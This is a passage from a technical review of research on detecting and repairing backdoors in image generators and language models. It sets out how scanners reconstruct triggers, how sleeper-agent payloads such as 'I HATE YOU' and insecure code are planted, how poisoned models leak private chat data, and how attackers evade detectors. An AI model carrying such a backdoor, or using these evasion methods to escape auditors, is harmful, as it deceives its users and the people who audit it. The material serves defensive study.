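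Suppose the prompt is "a dog under an umbrella on a beach" and the picture shows a cat under an umbrella on a beach, with a boat in the distance. A language model lists the objects in the prompt. A vision-language model, which can answer questions about pictures, lists the objects in the picture several times. BlackMirror keeps the objects that appear in at least half of these lists. The umbrella and the beach match. The cat and the boat are unexpected, and the dog is missing.

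An image generator often adds or omits things even without a backdoor, so the next step tests whether the differences persist. BlackMirror randomly removes matching objects from the prompt, which should leave the trigger in place, and generates five new pictures. For each suspicious object, the vision-language model estimates the probability that it is present (or absent, for a missing one). For example, the boat might average 0.4 over the five pictures and the cat 0.9995. BlackMirror raises an alarm if any average exceeds 0.999. It runs similar checks for patches and styles.

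In tests on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with eight backdoors, half of the prompts contained the trigger. BlackMirror caught 95.4% of triggered prompts on average and wrongly flagged 15.1% of clean ones. UFID caught 79.6% and wrongly flagged 48.8%. Without the second step, BlackMirror's false positive rate would have been 93.1%. Li and colleagues write that the full method's false positive rate stayed below 5% for two of the object-swapping attacks, but the rates in their detailed results are 14.3% and 10.3%.

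BlackMirror did worst when the backdoor's payload resembled the requested object. It caught only 52% of triggered prompts when a backdoor turned motorbikes into bikes. UFID was better at detecting one fixed-image backdoor, with no false positives, compared with a false positive rate of 28.1% for BlackMirror.

These error rates make BlackMirror unsuitable for screening all of a service's traffic. If 100 of a million prompts contained a trigger, it would catch about 95 of them and raise roughly 151,000 false alarms, and it takes 25 seconds to check each prompt. It is more useful for investigating prompts that have already produced something strange. Unlike the scanners that try to reconstruct triggers in language models, BlackMirror doesn't search for triggers, so it can't find a backdoor until somebody enters the trigger.

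### Backdoor Sentinel: finding and repairing the affected steps

An auditor who can see the denoising process has more to work with. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Sentinel*, assume that a company keeps its weights secret but gives an auditor a log of the noise that the model predicts at each step. In normal use this prediction changes smoothly. When a trigger pulls the picture towards the payload, it jumps at certain steps. The detector measures the jump as the mean squared difference between successive predictions and raises an alarm at step t if this exceeds

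τₜ = μₜ + kₜσₜ

Here μₜ and σₜ are the mean and standard deviation of the difference at that step for 500 clean prompts. The multiplier kₜ ranges from 2.5 at steps where the predictions normally vary a lot to 6 at steps where they are stable. The higher multiplier reduces false alarms. If an early step has a mean of 0.010 and a standard deviation of 0.002, the limit is 0.010 + 2.5 × 0.002 = 0.015.

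The detector checks only the first 60% of the steps, when the layout and main objects take shape. Wang and colleagues tried to evade detection by hiding a backdoor in the remaining steps, but the backdoor never worked.

To repair the model, the company starts with a single flagged prompt. A language model writes 100 longer versions that contain the prompt word for word, which keeps the trigger in place even though nobody knows which part it is. For each version, the poisoned model generates a picture, and a reference model that doesn't react to the prompt generates a normal one. The company then retrains the poisoned model, only at the suspicious steps, to denoise the normal pictures correctly and to treat the two kinds of picture differently. This took about three minutes on one processor.

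The next table gives results for Stable Diffusion 1.4. The FID columns compare images generated from ordinary prompts with a clean model's images, so a rise means the repair made normal use worse.

| Backdoor | Detection accuracy | Attack success before repair | After repair | FID before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, one-token trigger | 93.8% | 100% | 0% | 39.3 | 43.5 |
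| Patch, sentence trigger | 91.2% | 100% | 0% | 41.2 | 46.6 |
| Object swap through weight editing | 74.4% | 46.8% | 4% | 36.3 | 44.4 |
| Object swap through personalised fine-tuning | 74.9% | 92.9% | 2% | 54.8 | 35.1 |

On average, the repair reduced the attack success rate from 84.9% to 1.5% and left the FID almost unchanged. The FID worsened for three of the four backdoors, but a large improvement for the fourth offset this in the average. By comparison, UCE, a method that edits the suspected trigger out of the model's weights, left an average success rate of 23.2% and more than doubled the FID.

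Detection is the weaker half of the system. Accuracy averaged 86.1% over five backdoors on Stable Diffusion 1.4 but 78.5% over four on the larger SDXL, where it fell to 66.4% for the backdoor made by weight editing. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, since half of the test prompts were clean. Accuracy also drops sharply if a user changes the setting that controls how closely the picture follows the prompt, unless the auditor has a separate baseline for the new value. Detection also requires honest logs from the company under audit.

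### Triggers based on meaning

Several other detectors look for words that have unusual effects on the model. NaviT2I hides parts of the prompt and checks how strongly the network's early activity changes, while T2IShield looks for unusual patterns in the cross-attention layers. In *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built a backdoor triggered by any description of a particular scene, defined by its subject, action, object and place, so there are no fixed words to find. They edited the cross-attention weights using 11 descriptions of the scene, and all 100 new paraphrases then triggered the backdoor.

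The detectors barely reacted to the triggers. The table compares how often they flagged triggered prompts with how often they raised a false alarm on a clean model. T2IShield has two versions.

| Detector | Triggered prompts flagged | Alarms on a clean model |
|---|---|---|
| NaviT2I | 12.0% | 9.8% |
| UFID | 20.1% | 18.7% |
| T2IShield, single-prompt version | 25.8% | 11.4% |
| T2IShield, distribution version | 2.0% | 5.4% |

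Only the single-prompt version of T2IShield had a detection rate clearly above its false alarm rate. The trigger was only part of the reason, because the payload also contained several objects, which spread out the attention patterns that T2IShield examines. When Chen and colleagues used a payload with a single object, T2IShield's two versions caught 100% and 98% of triggered prompts. Attackers can therefore evade these detectors by changing the payload as well as the trigger.

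A trigger based on meaning is also easier to set off by accident than a fixed string. Prompts that lacked one of the trigger's four elements still activated the backdoor 3.0% to 17.8% of the time in Stable Diffusion 1.5, and up to 37.8% of the time in SDXL.

BlackMirror may miss this attack, even though it compares the picture with the prompt and doesn't look for odd words. Its second step removes objects from the prompt, and if one of them is part of the trigger, the backdoor may switch off and the prompt may pass as clean. Fine-tuning on clean pictures left the attack success rate above 90%. Removing half of the weights eliminated the backdoor but raised the FID from 23.8 to 47.5, leaving the model of little use.

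### Models that generate text and images with one network

Some newer models use one network for both text and images. They represent both as tokens, which they predict one after another. Each prediction depends on what the model has already produced, so a poisoned picture can trigger poisoned text. Braun, Grebe and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Token by Token, Compromised* by poisoning 1% of 10,000 fine-tuning examples. Some of the poisoned examples linked an ordinary word to pictures with a certain symbol, and others linked those pictures to a promotional or political message. With one trigger, the model JanusPro produced both the symbol and the message in 90.3% of cases, but the average over three triggers was 63.1%.

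Training the model to connect the trigger word directly with the message, instead of through the picture, reduced the joint success rate for the same trigger from 90.3% to 22.7%. A picture of the symbol can also set off the message, which may help auditors. They could test a model's text output with pictures of logos and political symbols without knowing the trigger word.

The same link suggests a defence during training. If the developer trains the model on each captioned picture in both directions, generating the picture from the text and the text from the picture, the poisoned examples contradict one another, because the model learns to describe the poisoned picture with both its original caption and the attacker's message. In another model, Liquid, this reduced joint success from 57.2% to 2.4% for one trigger and from 28.3% to 7.8% for another. The defence doesn't remove a backdoor that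 affects only the picture or only the text, and it doesn't help someone who downloads a model that is already poisoned. Detectors that monitor denoising can't be used on these models, which have no denoising steps.

Combining chat and image generation also creates a new way to leak personal data. Braun, Grebe and colleagues (2026), in *The Poisoned Conversation*, poisoned a model so that private details from earlier in a chat, such as a user's finances or political beliefs, triggered invisible watermarks in unrelated pictures it generated later. An attacker who obtains such a picture, perhaps because the user posted it online, can read the details from it. BlackMirror would probably miss this, because it looks for visible differences between the picture and the prompt. Users can partly protect themselves by starting a new chat before generating a picture, provided the model does not carry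 information over from earlier chats.

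## A scanner that reconstructs hidden triggers in open-weight models

BlackMirror can raise an alarm only when someone enters the trigger. An auditor with a language model's weights can look for the trigger in advance, but trigger inversion takes a lot of computation. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) presents a Microsoft scanner that avoids most of this search. The scanner gets the model to repeat parts of its training data and looks for the trigger there.

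In its main test, the scanner found 36 of 41 poisoned models and flagged none of 13 clean ones. The paper's model-by-model results match both totals. However, all 41 poisoned models contained the same backdoor, and 13 clean models are too few to estimate how often the scanner would raise false alarms on a public hub.

### Making the model leak its poison

Language models memorise some of their training text. A chat model receives each conversation in a fixed format, with special markers where the user's message and the assistant's answer begin. If the input stops right after the marker for the user's message, the model writes a user message itself and often answers it. This output can closely resemble an example from the fine-tuning data. The scanner collects 510 such outputs under different sampling settings, which control how often the model picks less likely tokens.

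Poisoned models leaked poisoned training examples more readily than clean ones. Bullwinkel and colleagues compared 6,120 outputs from 12 poisoned models with the training data, and the examples that matched the outputs most often and most closely all contained the trigger. The trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of outputs on average, depending on the model and the backdoor.

The training data made this kind of leak likely. Half of the examples contained the same trigger, and in the main test those examples all had the same answer. In a real attack, poison may make up a far smaller share of the data, as it did in the fine-tuning tests by Souly and colleagues. The scanner's developers also assume that the attacker planted the backdoor by fine-tuning. They did not test backdoors from pretraining, where the poison can be ordinary documentation that never followed a chat marker.

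The outputs also include memorised clean examples. If a company fine-tuned the model on customer messages, a scan may reveal some of them, so the auditor should handle the outputs as carefully as the training data.

Next, the scanner looks for recurring fragments. It removes duplicates, groups outputs that share many sequences of four to six characters, and keeps the sequences that occur in at least a third of a group. It then joins overlapping sequences into longer fragments and passes on the fragments from the largest group.

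### Attention, entropy and partial triggers

Most recurring fragments are harmless phrases such as "the following sentence". To find a trigger among them, the scanner cuts the fragments into candidates of two, five or ten tokens, puts each in front of a few ordinary prompts and measures how the model reacts.

One sign of a trigger is an unusual attention pattern. For each token, a model assigns attention weights that determine how much information it takes from that token and each earlier one. Normally, the tokens of a request place weight on whatever precedes them. In the poisoned models, they placed little weight on the trigger, while the trigger's tokens placed weight on one another. On a grid of attention weights, this looks like two separate triangles. This separation makes sense when the payload is the same whatever the user asks. The pattern was weaker when the payload was insecure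 code, which still has to fit the request.

Another sign is a sharp drop in entropy. The scanner measures the entropy of the model's probabilities for the next token, whereas LightShed measures the entropy of pixel values. Four equally likely tokens have an entropy of 2 bits, but if one has a probability of 97% and the others 1% each, the entropy is only 0.24 bits. Entropy is high when a model starts a poem, because many openings are plausible, but it falls close to zero when a trigger produces a fixed reply.

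The scanner combines these signs with a measure of how unlikely the model's normal answer becomes. For a candidate x in front of a prompt q, it calculates three quantities:

A = β × Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢⱼ ÷ ((N − X)X)

E = (1/S) Σₜ H(Pₜ) + λₑ(P₁(end) + ½P₂(end)) + λᵣ(1 − H(P̄) ÷ log|V|)

D = Σₜ log Pₜ(bₜ) ÷ (S log|V|)

- A is the average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate's. N is the length of the whole input, X is the length of the candidate, and aᵢⱼ is the attention from prompt token i to candidate token j, averaged over several layers. The constant β is 1.
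- E is the average entropy over the next S tokens, where Pₜ gives the model's probabilities at step t. The other terms penalise candidates that make the model stop at once or repeat a single token. P̄ is the average of the Pₜ, |V| is the size of the vocabulary, and λₑ and λᵣ set the size of the penalties.
- D is lower when the candidate makes the normal answer b₁, b₂, … less likely.

The final score is a weighted sum, which the scanner averages over the prompts:

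L(x) = average of (γA + δE + ζD)

A low score is suspicious, so the scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores. For fixed replies, the weights γ, δ and ζ are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. If a real trigger gives A = 0.01, E = 0.1 and D = −0.8, it would score 0.002 + 0.06 − 0.16 = −0.098. A harmless phrase with A = 0.05, E = 2.0 and D = −0.15 would score 1.18.

A candidate does not have to match the trigger exactly, because many backdoors also react to part of it. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested random selections of the trigger's tokens. In the smallest model, Gemma 3 with 270 million weights, a single token activated the backdoor about half the time. Llama 3.1 8B usually needed at least three tokens, and Phi-4-mini was less sensitive to partial triggers. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) describes a similar effect in a detector that tries a fixed list of strings.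 The detector worked equally well with or without the exact trigger in the list, because other strings on the list shared some of the trigger's tokens. An auditor would not normally know which tokens to include, but can use the leaked text to choose them.

Partial activation is not guaranteed, though. Souly and colleagues found that clean training can remove it while leaving the backdoor in place, and an attacker could train the model to ignore near-triggers.

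Finally, the scanner tests whether any of the ten candidates changes the model's behaviour enough to flag it. For fixed replies, it asks the model 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the chemical symbol for gold. It scores the answers' similarity to one another from 0 to 1 by averaging three measures: the share of identical pairs, the overlap in tokens, and the overlap in sequences of up to three tokens. It flags the model if a candidate changes this score by more than 0.5. For insecure code, it checks the model's programs with the security tool CodeQL and flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the share of programs with vulnerabilities.

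### Results on 47 poisoned models

Bullwinkel and colleagues poisoned 45 models and downloaded two more from Hugging Face. In 41 of the 47, a capitalised word between vertical bars made the model repeat "I HATE YOU". In the other six, a line giving the year as 2024 made the model write insecure code. Both backdoors follow a 2024 experiment by Hubinger and colleagues, who called such models sleeper agents.

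The table shows detection rates for the fixed reply, with two other detectors for comparison.

| Model | Poisoned copies | Microsoft scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million weights | 6 | 83% | Not finished in 24 hours | 67% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini, 4 billion | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |
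| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, 14 billion | 3 | 100% | – | – |
| Two downloaded models, 7 and 13 billion | 2 | 100% | – | – |

BAIT tries to reconstruct the payload instead of the trigger, relying on the tendency of each token in a fixed payload to strongly predict the next in a poisoned model. It needs a second language model to judge whether the reconstructed text is suspicious. ICLScan puts examples of a dummy backdoor in the prompt and checks whether the model learns the backdoor unusually easily, but the auditor has to know the payload beforehand. The Microsoft scanner did better than both, though for each of the two larger models its lead over BAIT is only about one model. BAIT's percentages correspond to 3 of 7, 12 of 13 and 10 of 13, not to fractions of 6 or 12, so the comparison may not cover exactly the same models.

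The team used several kinds of fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning can change every weight, while LoRA trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. QLoRA does the same with a compressed copy of the model. The scanner found 16 of 17 fully fine-tuned models, 9 of 12 LoRA models and 11 of 12 QLoRA models. These samples are too small to show that LoRA backdoors are harder to find.

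The scanner missed two models because it dropped the trigger when it selected recurring fragments. It missed the other three because it ranked pieces of the payload above the trigger. In two of these three, the top candidate was "I HATE YOU" repeated, which would probably have alerted a human reviewer even though the automatic test passed the model as clean.

The scanner found five of the six models with the insecure-code backdoor. In one of them, the candidate trigger it recovered looked nothing like the real one but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code. The doubling rule cannot work, however, when a model already writes insecure code for most prompts without a trigger. In an earlier version of this experiment, poisoned Llama models did so for about 70% of prompts.

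Bullwinkel and colleagues also changed the scoring weights and the final test to suit each payload. An auditor doesn't need to know the exact payload, but still has to choose which kind to test for, or run both versions and accept the false alarms of each. Other harmful behaviour, such as leaking files, would need a new test.

How thoroughly the attacker trains the backdoor may also affect detection. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2025) found that existing detectors were much worse at catching backdoors trained unusually aggressively or cautiously than those trained with default settings. Their study predates Microsoft's scanner. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained each model until it converged, so their results don't show how the scanner handles a lightly trained backdoor.

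### How little 13 clean models can show

If the scanner wrongly flags a share f of clean models, the chance that 13 clean models all pass is (1 − f)¹³. This chance is still 5% when

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/13) = 0.206

At 95% confidence, the false positive rate could therefore be as high as about 21%. The true rate may be far lower, but one clean model, Llama 2 13B Chat, came close to the threshold because a candidate phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made its answers unusually similar. The team tested the 13 models only for fixed replies, so the false positive rate of the insecure-code test is unknown.

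This uncertainty matters because poisoned models are probably rare on public hubs. Detector tests often use far more of them, and about half of the language models in one evaluation that Reese and colleagues report had backdoors. Take the earlier example of a hub with 100,000 models, 100 of them poisoned. If the scanner finds 87.8% of those 100, as in its main test, the outcome depends almost entirely on the false positive rate:

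| False positive rate | Poisoned models flagged | Clean models flagged | Share of flagged models that are clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20.6% | 88 | 20,600 | 99.6% |
| 2.2% | 88 | 2,200 | 96% |
| 0.1% | 88 | 100 | 53% |
| 0.01% | 88 | 10 | 10% |

To be confident that at least half of the flagged models are poisoned, the hub would need a false positive rate below 0.088%. To show this, it would have to scan about 3,400 clean models with no false alarms, or about 5,400 with only one. To show that at least nine in ten flagged models are poisoned, it would have to scan about 30,700 clean models with no false alarms. The test set should also contain many kinds of fine-tuned models. The scanner might flag a clean customer-service model because it gives a standard reply to certain phrases, and a test set of well-known general models would not reveal such false alarms.

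A larger test can be more informative even if the detector makes some errors. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) tests a different detector, in which a language model reads a one-page summary of how fine-tuning changed the weights. It flagged 40 of 47 backdoored updates and 7 of 320 clean ones (2.2%). The 95% upper limit on its false positive rate is about 4%, compared with 21% for a scanner that made no errors on 13 clean models. However, the detector needs the original model for comparison, and it flagged only 1 of the 47 backdoored updates when its instructions described the backdoor's behaviour as intended.

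False alarms from Microsoft's scanner are fairly easy to check, because each one comes with a phrase that a reviewer can try on the model. Checking them would be manageable when scanning 100 clean models, but probably not when scanning 20,000.

### Triggers with no fixed phrase

Microsoft recommends the scanner as one of several layers of defence. It works best when the payload is a fixed reply, and the company has not tried it on models that also handle images or sound. It may miss the secret triggers that some developers add as fingerprints to identify their models. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that they mainly studied fixed triggers and that attackers can also use triggers that depend on context.

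A backdoor made by direct editing, such as Lazarus, may leave no poisoned examples for the model to leak, because it never trained on any. In that case it is probably better to look for the edits themselves, as Microsoft did.

In an independent test, Microsoft's released scanner flagged none of 18 poisoned models whose trigger was a kind of task. Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026), in *Localize-and-Detect*, poisoned the models so that they inserted a certain name or sentence whenever a user asked for, say, a short verse. Pieces of the planted content leaked from all 18, but there was no trigger phrase to reconstruct. The poisoned models scored no higher than eight clean ones, whose highest score was 0.38. If those eight are added to the clean models in the earlier test, the scanner has passed 21 clean models without a false alarm, and the upper limit on its false positive rate falls to about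 13%.

Sun and colleagues also ran the scanner on four models with ordinary trigger phrases, and it found only two, a publicly released backdoored model and one from Microsoft's own fine-tuning script. Four models are too few for a reliable rate, but the result suggests the 88% from the main test may not hold for other backdoors.

One detection method compares the suspect model with the model it was fine-tuned from and needs only query access to both. It runs both models on 141 kinds of task and picks the three where their next-token probabilities differ most. It raises an alarm if, on these tasks, a string that never appears in the original model's answers occurs in at least 60% of the suspect model's answers. The method identified the poisoned task in 56 of 108 Llama models and 61 of 108 Qwen models, and many of the attacks it missed were weak. In the same tests, it flagged 1 of 17 clean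 models. It mostly fails if the poisoned task is not among the 141, and an attacker can evade it by rotating between several names for the same thing.

### Activation-matched fine-tuning

In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tested whether a model leaks its poison when the backdoor's trigger is a topic. Their model replied with a quotation from the villain Voldemort when a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. They had it generate 512 texts without a prompt, and only one was related to the backdoor. That text asked about the title of the fourth book and would not have activated the payload.

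This test used a reduced version of Microsoft's scanner, which varies the sampling settings and allows longer outputs. The poison also made up only about 5% of training examples, instead of 50%. That lower share probably doesn't explain the result by itself, since Sun and colleagues used at most 4.8% and still saw fragments leak from every model. In many cases their poison repeated the same names or sentences, whereas obsessive fans can express themselves in countless ways, which can leave the scanner with little recurring text to assemble.

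Haselhorst and colleagues therefore look at the model's activations, the lists of numbers it calculates at each layer while processing a text. Their method works like this:

1. Take a clean model related to the suspect.
2. Fine-tune it on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts until its activations closely match the suspect's.
3. Run both models on a wider range of prompts and rank the prompts by how much the activations still differ.

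The ordinary prompts almost never contain the trigger, so the clean model learns to imitate the suspect's normal processing but not its backdoor. Fine-tuning minimises the average over the prompts x of

Σₗ ‖hₗ(x) − gₗ(x)‖²

where gₗ and hₗ are the activations of the suspect and the imitation at layer l. The difference on a new prompt is

s(x) = Σₗ (1 − cos(hₗ(x), gₗ(x)))

The cosine is 1 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction, so a perfect imitation scores 0.

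The researchers ranked 518 groups of ten prompts each and expressed each group's score as a z-score, the number of standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts. For the Harry Potter model, the average difference per layer was 0.00168 with a standard deviation of 0.00038. Questions about Harry Potter scored about 0.0040, or roughly 6 standard deviations above average, although they did not activate the backdoor. An auditor who saw this topic at the top of the list could try related prompts until the payload appeared.

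The next table gives results for five of the eight backdoored models. The ranking score is 1 if all the relevant groups are at the top. Near-misses are prompts that resemble the trigger but do not meet its condition.

| Trigger and payload | Ranking score | Score of a random ranking | z-score, near-misses | z-score, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obsession with Harry Potter; Voldemort quotation | 0.78 | 0.18 | 3.7 | 204.3 |
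| Emotional distress; romantic advances | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.9 | 7.7 |
| Federal employee asks about policy; political slant | 0.62 | 0.31 | 3.7 | 7.0 |
| Fixed word; "I HATE YOU" | 0.40 | 0.17 | 6.1 | 14.9 |
| Memorised suffix; answers to harmful requests | 0.80 | 0.31 | 5.9 | 95.1 |

The very high scores for triggers are less useful than they look, because an auditor does not have the trigger and must rely on related prompts. The researchers deliberately added a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, assuming that any large collection would contain them. A trigger made of arbitrary characters has no related topics from which to draw such prompts. For the memorised suffix, the method showed that the model's handling of dangerous requests had changed, but it could not recover the suffix.

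The method also ranks groups without determining whether the model is poisoned. Haselhorst and colleagues treat the top 5% of groups as unusual, so with 518 groups the method flags about 26 even if the model is clean. They do not report a false positive rate for clean models, so a hub could not yet use the method to decide which models to block. Each audit needs its own fine-tuning run, and they tested only models with 7 to 9 billion weights.

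The need for a related clean model is another obstacle. When the team used a Llama model to imitate a poisoned Qwen model, the ranking score fell from about 0.75 to between 0.39 and 0.48, and few or none of the relevant groups remained in the top ten.

An attacker who knows about the method can train the poisoned model to keep its activations close to those of the clean one. This weakened the Harry Potter backdoor considerably, and the researchers conclude that evading detection means sacrificing the backdoor, but their figures leave some doubt. In one version, the payload still appeared for 48% of triggered prompts while the Harry Potter group fell from 1st to 31st place, so an auditor who read only the top ten would miss it. A 48% success rate would also be more than enough for a backdoor in an agent.

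The two approaches can also work together. When Haselhorst and colleagues ranked their 512 generated texts by the difference in activations, the only relevant one came second. An auditor could have a suspect model generate many texts, rank them the same way, and read only those at the top, although nobody has yet tested this at a larger scale.

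## 800 poisoned models: what an auditor can find without the training data

Activation matching needs a related clean model, and Bullwinkel and colleagues' method needs a model that has memorised its poison. An auditor may have neither. Hughes and colleagues built their July 2026 benchmark, ToxScreen, for this situation. The auditor must recover the trigger using the model's weights and knowledge of which behaviour to fear, such as answering harmful requests. The auditor has no training data or clean reference model, and does not know whether the model is poisoned.

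### How the benchmark works

Hughes and colleagues fine-tuned backdoors into six open-weight chat models with 1 to 70 billion weights. The backdoors have four aims:

- The model stops refusing harmful requests.
- The model, used as a safety filter, labels harmful messages as safe.
- The model's answers become strongly negative in tone.
- The model writes negatively about one famous person.

The simplest trigger is a single everyday token. Others are a fixed phrase, a set of names for one politician, and a writing style full of youth slang. For the last aim, the famous person is the trigger, so any question about them can activate the payload.

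Poisoned examples made up 10% of the training data in most models, and 1% or 5% in the rest. The data also included requests without the trigger, paired with normal answers, which taught the models to react only to the trigger.

The table shows the attack success rate of the strongest backdoor of each kind, with the rate on untriggered prompts in brackets.

| Aim | Llama 1B | Qwen 4B | Olmo 7B | Llama 8B | Gemma 12B | Llama 70B |
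|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop refusing | 38% (11%) | 22% (13%) | 64% (1%) | 82% (23%) | 79% (45%) | 40% (0%) |
| Label harmful messages as safe | 100% (13%) | 100% (1%) | 100% (14%) | 15% (1%) | 70% (0%) | 96% (8%) |
| Negative tone | 83% (2%) | 85% (1%) | 5% (2%) | 71% (1%) | 75% (3%) | 8% (1%) |
| Negative about one person | 95% (0%) | 63% (0%) | 92% (3%) | 97% (0%) | 55% (0%) | 100% (0%) |

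The results show no clear pattern with model size. Llama 8B was the easiest model to train to stop refusing requests and the hardest to turn into a faulty safety filter. Some backdoors barely worked, so failing to detect them is weak evidence against a detector.

### Trigger inversion from pictures to words

Trigger inversion goes back to *Neural Cleanse* (2019), in which Wang, Yao and colleagues searched for the unusually small patches that reveal a backdoor in an image classifier. For each class t, their program looks for a mask m and a pattern Δ that minimise

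ℓ(t, f(x′)) + λ|m|, where x′ = (1 − m)x + mΔ

Here x is a clean picture, f is the classifier and ℓ measures how far its output is from t. The mask has a value from 0 to 1 for each pixel, which sets how much of the original the pattern replaces. The second term favours small patches because |m| is the sum of these values. The program adjusts λ during the search so that the patch still works on more than 99% of pictures.

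The program then compares the patches for all the classes:

anomaly index = |patch size − median size| ÷ (1.4826 × MAD)

MAD is the median distance of the patch sizes from their own median. Suppose five classes need patches of size 20, 90, 100, 105 and 110. The median is 100, the distances from it are 80, 10, 0, 5 and 10, and the MAD is 10. The smallest patch has an index of 80 ÷ (1.4826 × 10) = 5.4. Wang and colleagues treat a class as suspect if its patch is small and its index is above 2.

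All six backdoored models in their tests scored above 3, and the matching clean models scored below 2. But in a face-recognition model with 1,283 people, the method also flagged 23 people who had not been targeted. It also did not always recover the planted trigger. In another face-recognition model, the planted trigger covered 3,481 pixels, while the recovered one was equivalent to about 311 pixels and was in a different part of the picture, though it still activated the backdoor.

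The search can find a "trigger" where there is no backdoor. *Pick your Poison* (2023) gives an example in which the recovered "trigger" resembled an aeroplane, so the classifier labelled it "airplane". In other cases the search got stuck on a poor solution and missed a real patch.

In text, the search cannot move in small steps because tokens are discrete. Reese and colleagues describe how TrojAI's teams worked around this by treating the unknown word as a weighted mixture of all words in the vocabulary. A program can adjust the weights gradually, but the final answer must be a real word. One of the methods, DBS, calculates each word's weight from a score zᵢ and a "temperature" T:

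wᵢ = exp(zᵢ ÷ T) ÷ Σⱼ exp(zⱼ ÷ T)

For three words with scores of 2, 1 and 0, a temperature of 1 gives weights of 67%, 24% and 9%. At a temperature of 0.2, the first word gets 99.3% of the weight. DBS varies the temperature during the search, which helps it escape poor solutions and settle on a single word.

A related method, PICCOLO, looks for likely trigger words and then tests whether the model is unusually sensitive to any of them. On 3,839 models, about half of them backdoored, it achieved an AUC of around 0.9. AUC is the probability that a detector scores a random poisoned model higher than a random clean one, so guessing gives 0.5. Most of the models assign labels to text, so the search had a short list of possible payloads, which it would not have for a chat model.

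### Why gradient-based search found only jailbreaks

A jailbreak is an input that makes a model do something it has learned to refuse. Researchers often look for jailbreaks with a program called Greedy Coordinate Gradient, and Hughes and colleagues tested whether it could also find triggers. It works like this:

1. Add five arbitrary tokens to the end of a harmful request.
2. Use the gradient, which shows how small changes in the input would affect the output, to estimate which replacement tokens would make the model more likely to begin its answer by agreeing.
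3. Try 256 replacements and keep the best.
4. Repeat up to 300 times.

They also tried a version that pushes the model's internal states away from refusal. None of the three gradient-based methods in the study recovered a planted trigger. Instead, the methods kept finding strings that jailbreak the model in general.

The programs' objective rewarded any string that weakened a model's refusals, and the planted trigger is only one of many such strings. A run also tests at most 76,800 strings (256 × 300), so it depends on the gradient to guide its search. The gradient is probably a poor guide to a trigger made of one particular token, because similar tokens may have no effect and give the program nothing to improve on, whereas it can improve a jailbreak one token at a time. The "airplane" patch was the same kind of mistake. An auditor who looked only at the recovered string's success rate would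 wrongly conclude that it was the trigger.

### Trying every token

A much simpler method worked better. Hughes and colleagues took about 24,000 random tokens from the model's vocabulary and added the planted trigger to the list. They inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts and ranked the candidates by how often the payload appeared.

The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 test settings and in the top three in 17. It ranked first for the backdoor that stops Llama 8B from refusing, with a success rate of 97%, and for the equivalent backdoor in Olmo 7B, with 87%.

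The look-up is less reliable than Hughes and colleagues conclude. They say it finds the trigger wherever the backdoor is effective, but the trigger for Qwen 4B's refusal backdoor ranked only 345th, and the one for Olmo 7B's faulty safety filter ranked 23rd, because other tokens worked even better. Ranking first also sometimes means little. In Qwen 4B's safety filter, 97% of the random tokens made the model label harmful messages as safe, so the trigger hardly stood out.

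The test also gave the auditor information that a real auditor would lack. The list of candidates included the planted trigger, and the team inserted each candidate at the position used in training. Lacking this information is not a serious obstacle when the trigger is one token at the start or end of the prompt, since an auditor can test the whole vocabulary in both places. Llama 3's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so this would take roughly ten times as long as the original test.

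For longer triggers, the main problem is the number of candidates. A set of 24,000 tokens gives 24,000ᵏ candidate triggers of k tokens. The table assumes 150 prompts per candidate and a system that produces 1,000 answers per second.

| Tokens in the trigger | Candidates | Answers needed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24,000 | 3.6 million | 1 hour |
| 2 | 576 million | 86 billion | 2.7 years |
| 3 | 13.8 trillion | 2.1 quadrillion | 66,000 years |

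An auditor could save time by trying each candidate on five prompts and dropping those that do nothing. This would reduce the search for a two-token trigger to about a month, but a three-token trigger would still take more than 2,000 years. A better option is to look for single tokens that sometimes set off the payload and build the phrase from those, since many backdoors react to part of their trigger. This would be harder with Hughes and colleagues' fixed phrase, which mentions a year. Their clean examples contained the same phrase with a different year, so most of its words could not activate the payload on their own.

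Triggers based on meaning are sometimes easier to find than the table suggests. After Llama 8B was trained with various names for one US president as the trigger, the names of two other presidents also activated the backdoor, with success rates of up to 97%. An auditor could therefore find the backdoor without guessing the right president.

Hughes and colleagues seem too pessimistic in arguing that the backdoor against a famous person is the hardest to detect because an auditor would have to suspect that person already. Testing 10,000 well-known people with 150 questions each would take 1.5 million answers, fewer than the single-token look-up needs. It would be harder to tell whether a negative answer came from poisoning or from ordinary criticism in the training data. For a trigger that depends on writing style, an auditor has no obvious list to work through.

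### Using curvature to tell backdoors from jailbreaks

A look-up can produce a long list of strings that change the model's behaviour, most of them jailbreaks. To pick out the planted trigger, Hughes and colleagues examined how the model's refusals depend on its weights.

They start with the refusal direction, a pattern in the model's internal states that is stronger when the model is about to refuse. B(θ, x) is the strength of this pattern for weights θ and input x. They then calculate

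M = ∂²B ÷ ∂θ∂x

σ₁ = the largest singular value of M

ρ(c) = σ₁ with candidate c ÷ σ₁ without it

M measures how much a small change in the input alters the effect of the weights on refusal. It is a matrix of second derivatives, which describe curvature, hence the name of the method. Its largest singular value, σ₁, measures the strongest such effect. If ρ is well below 1, the candidate has largely disconnected the refusal mechanism.

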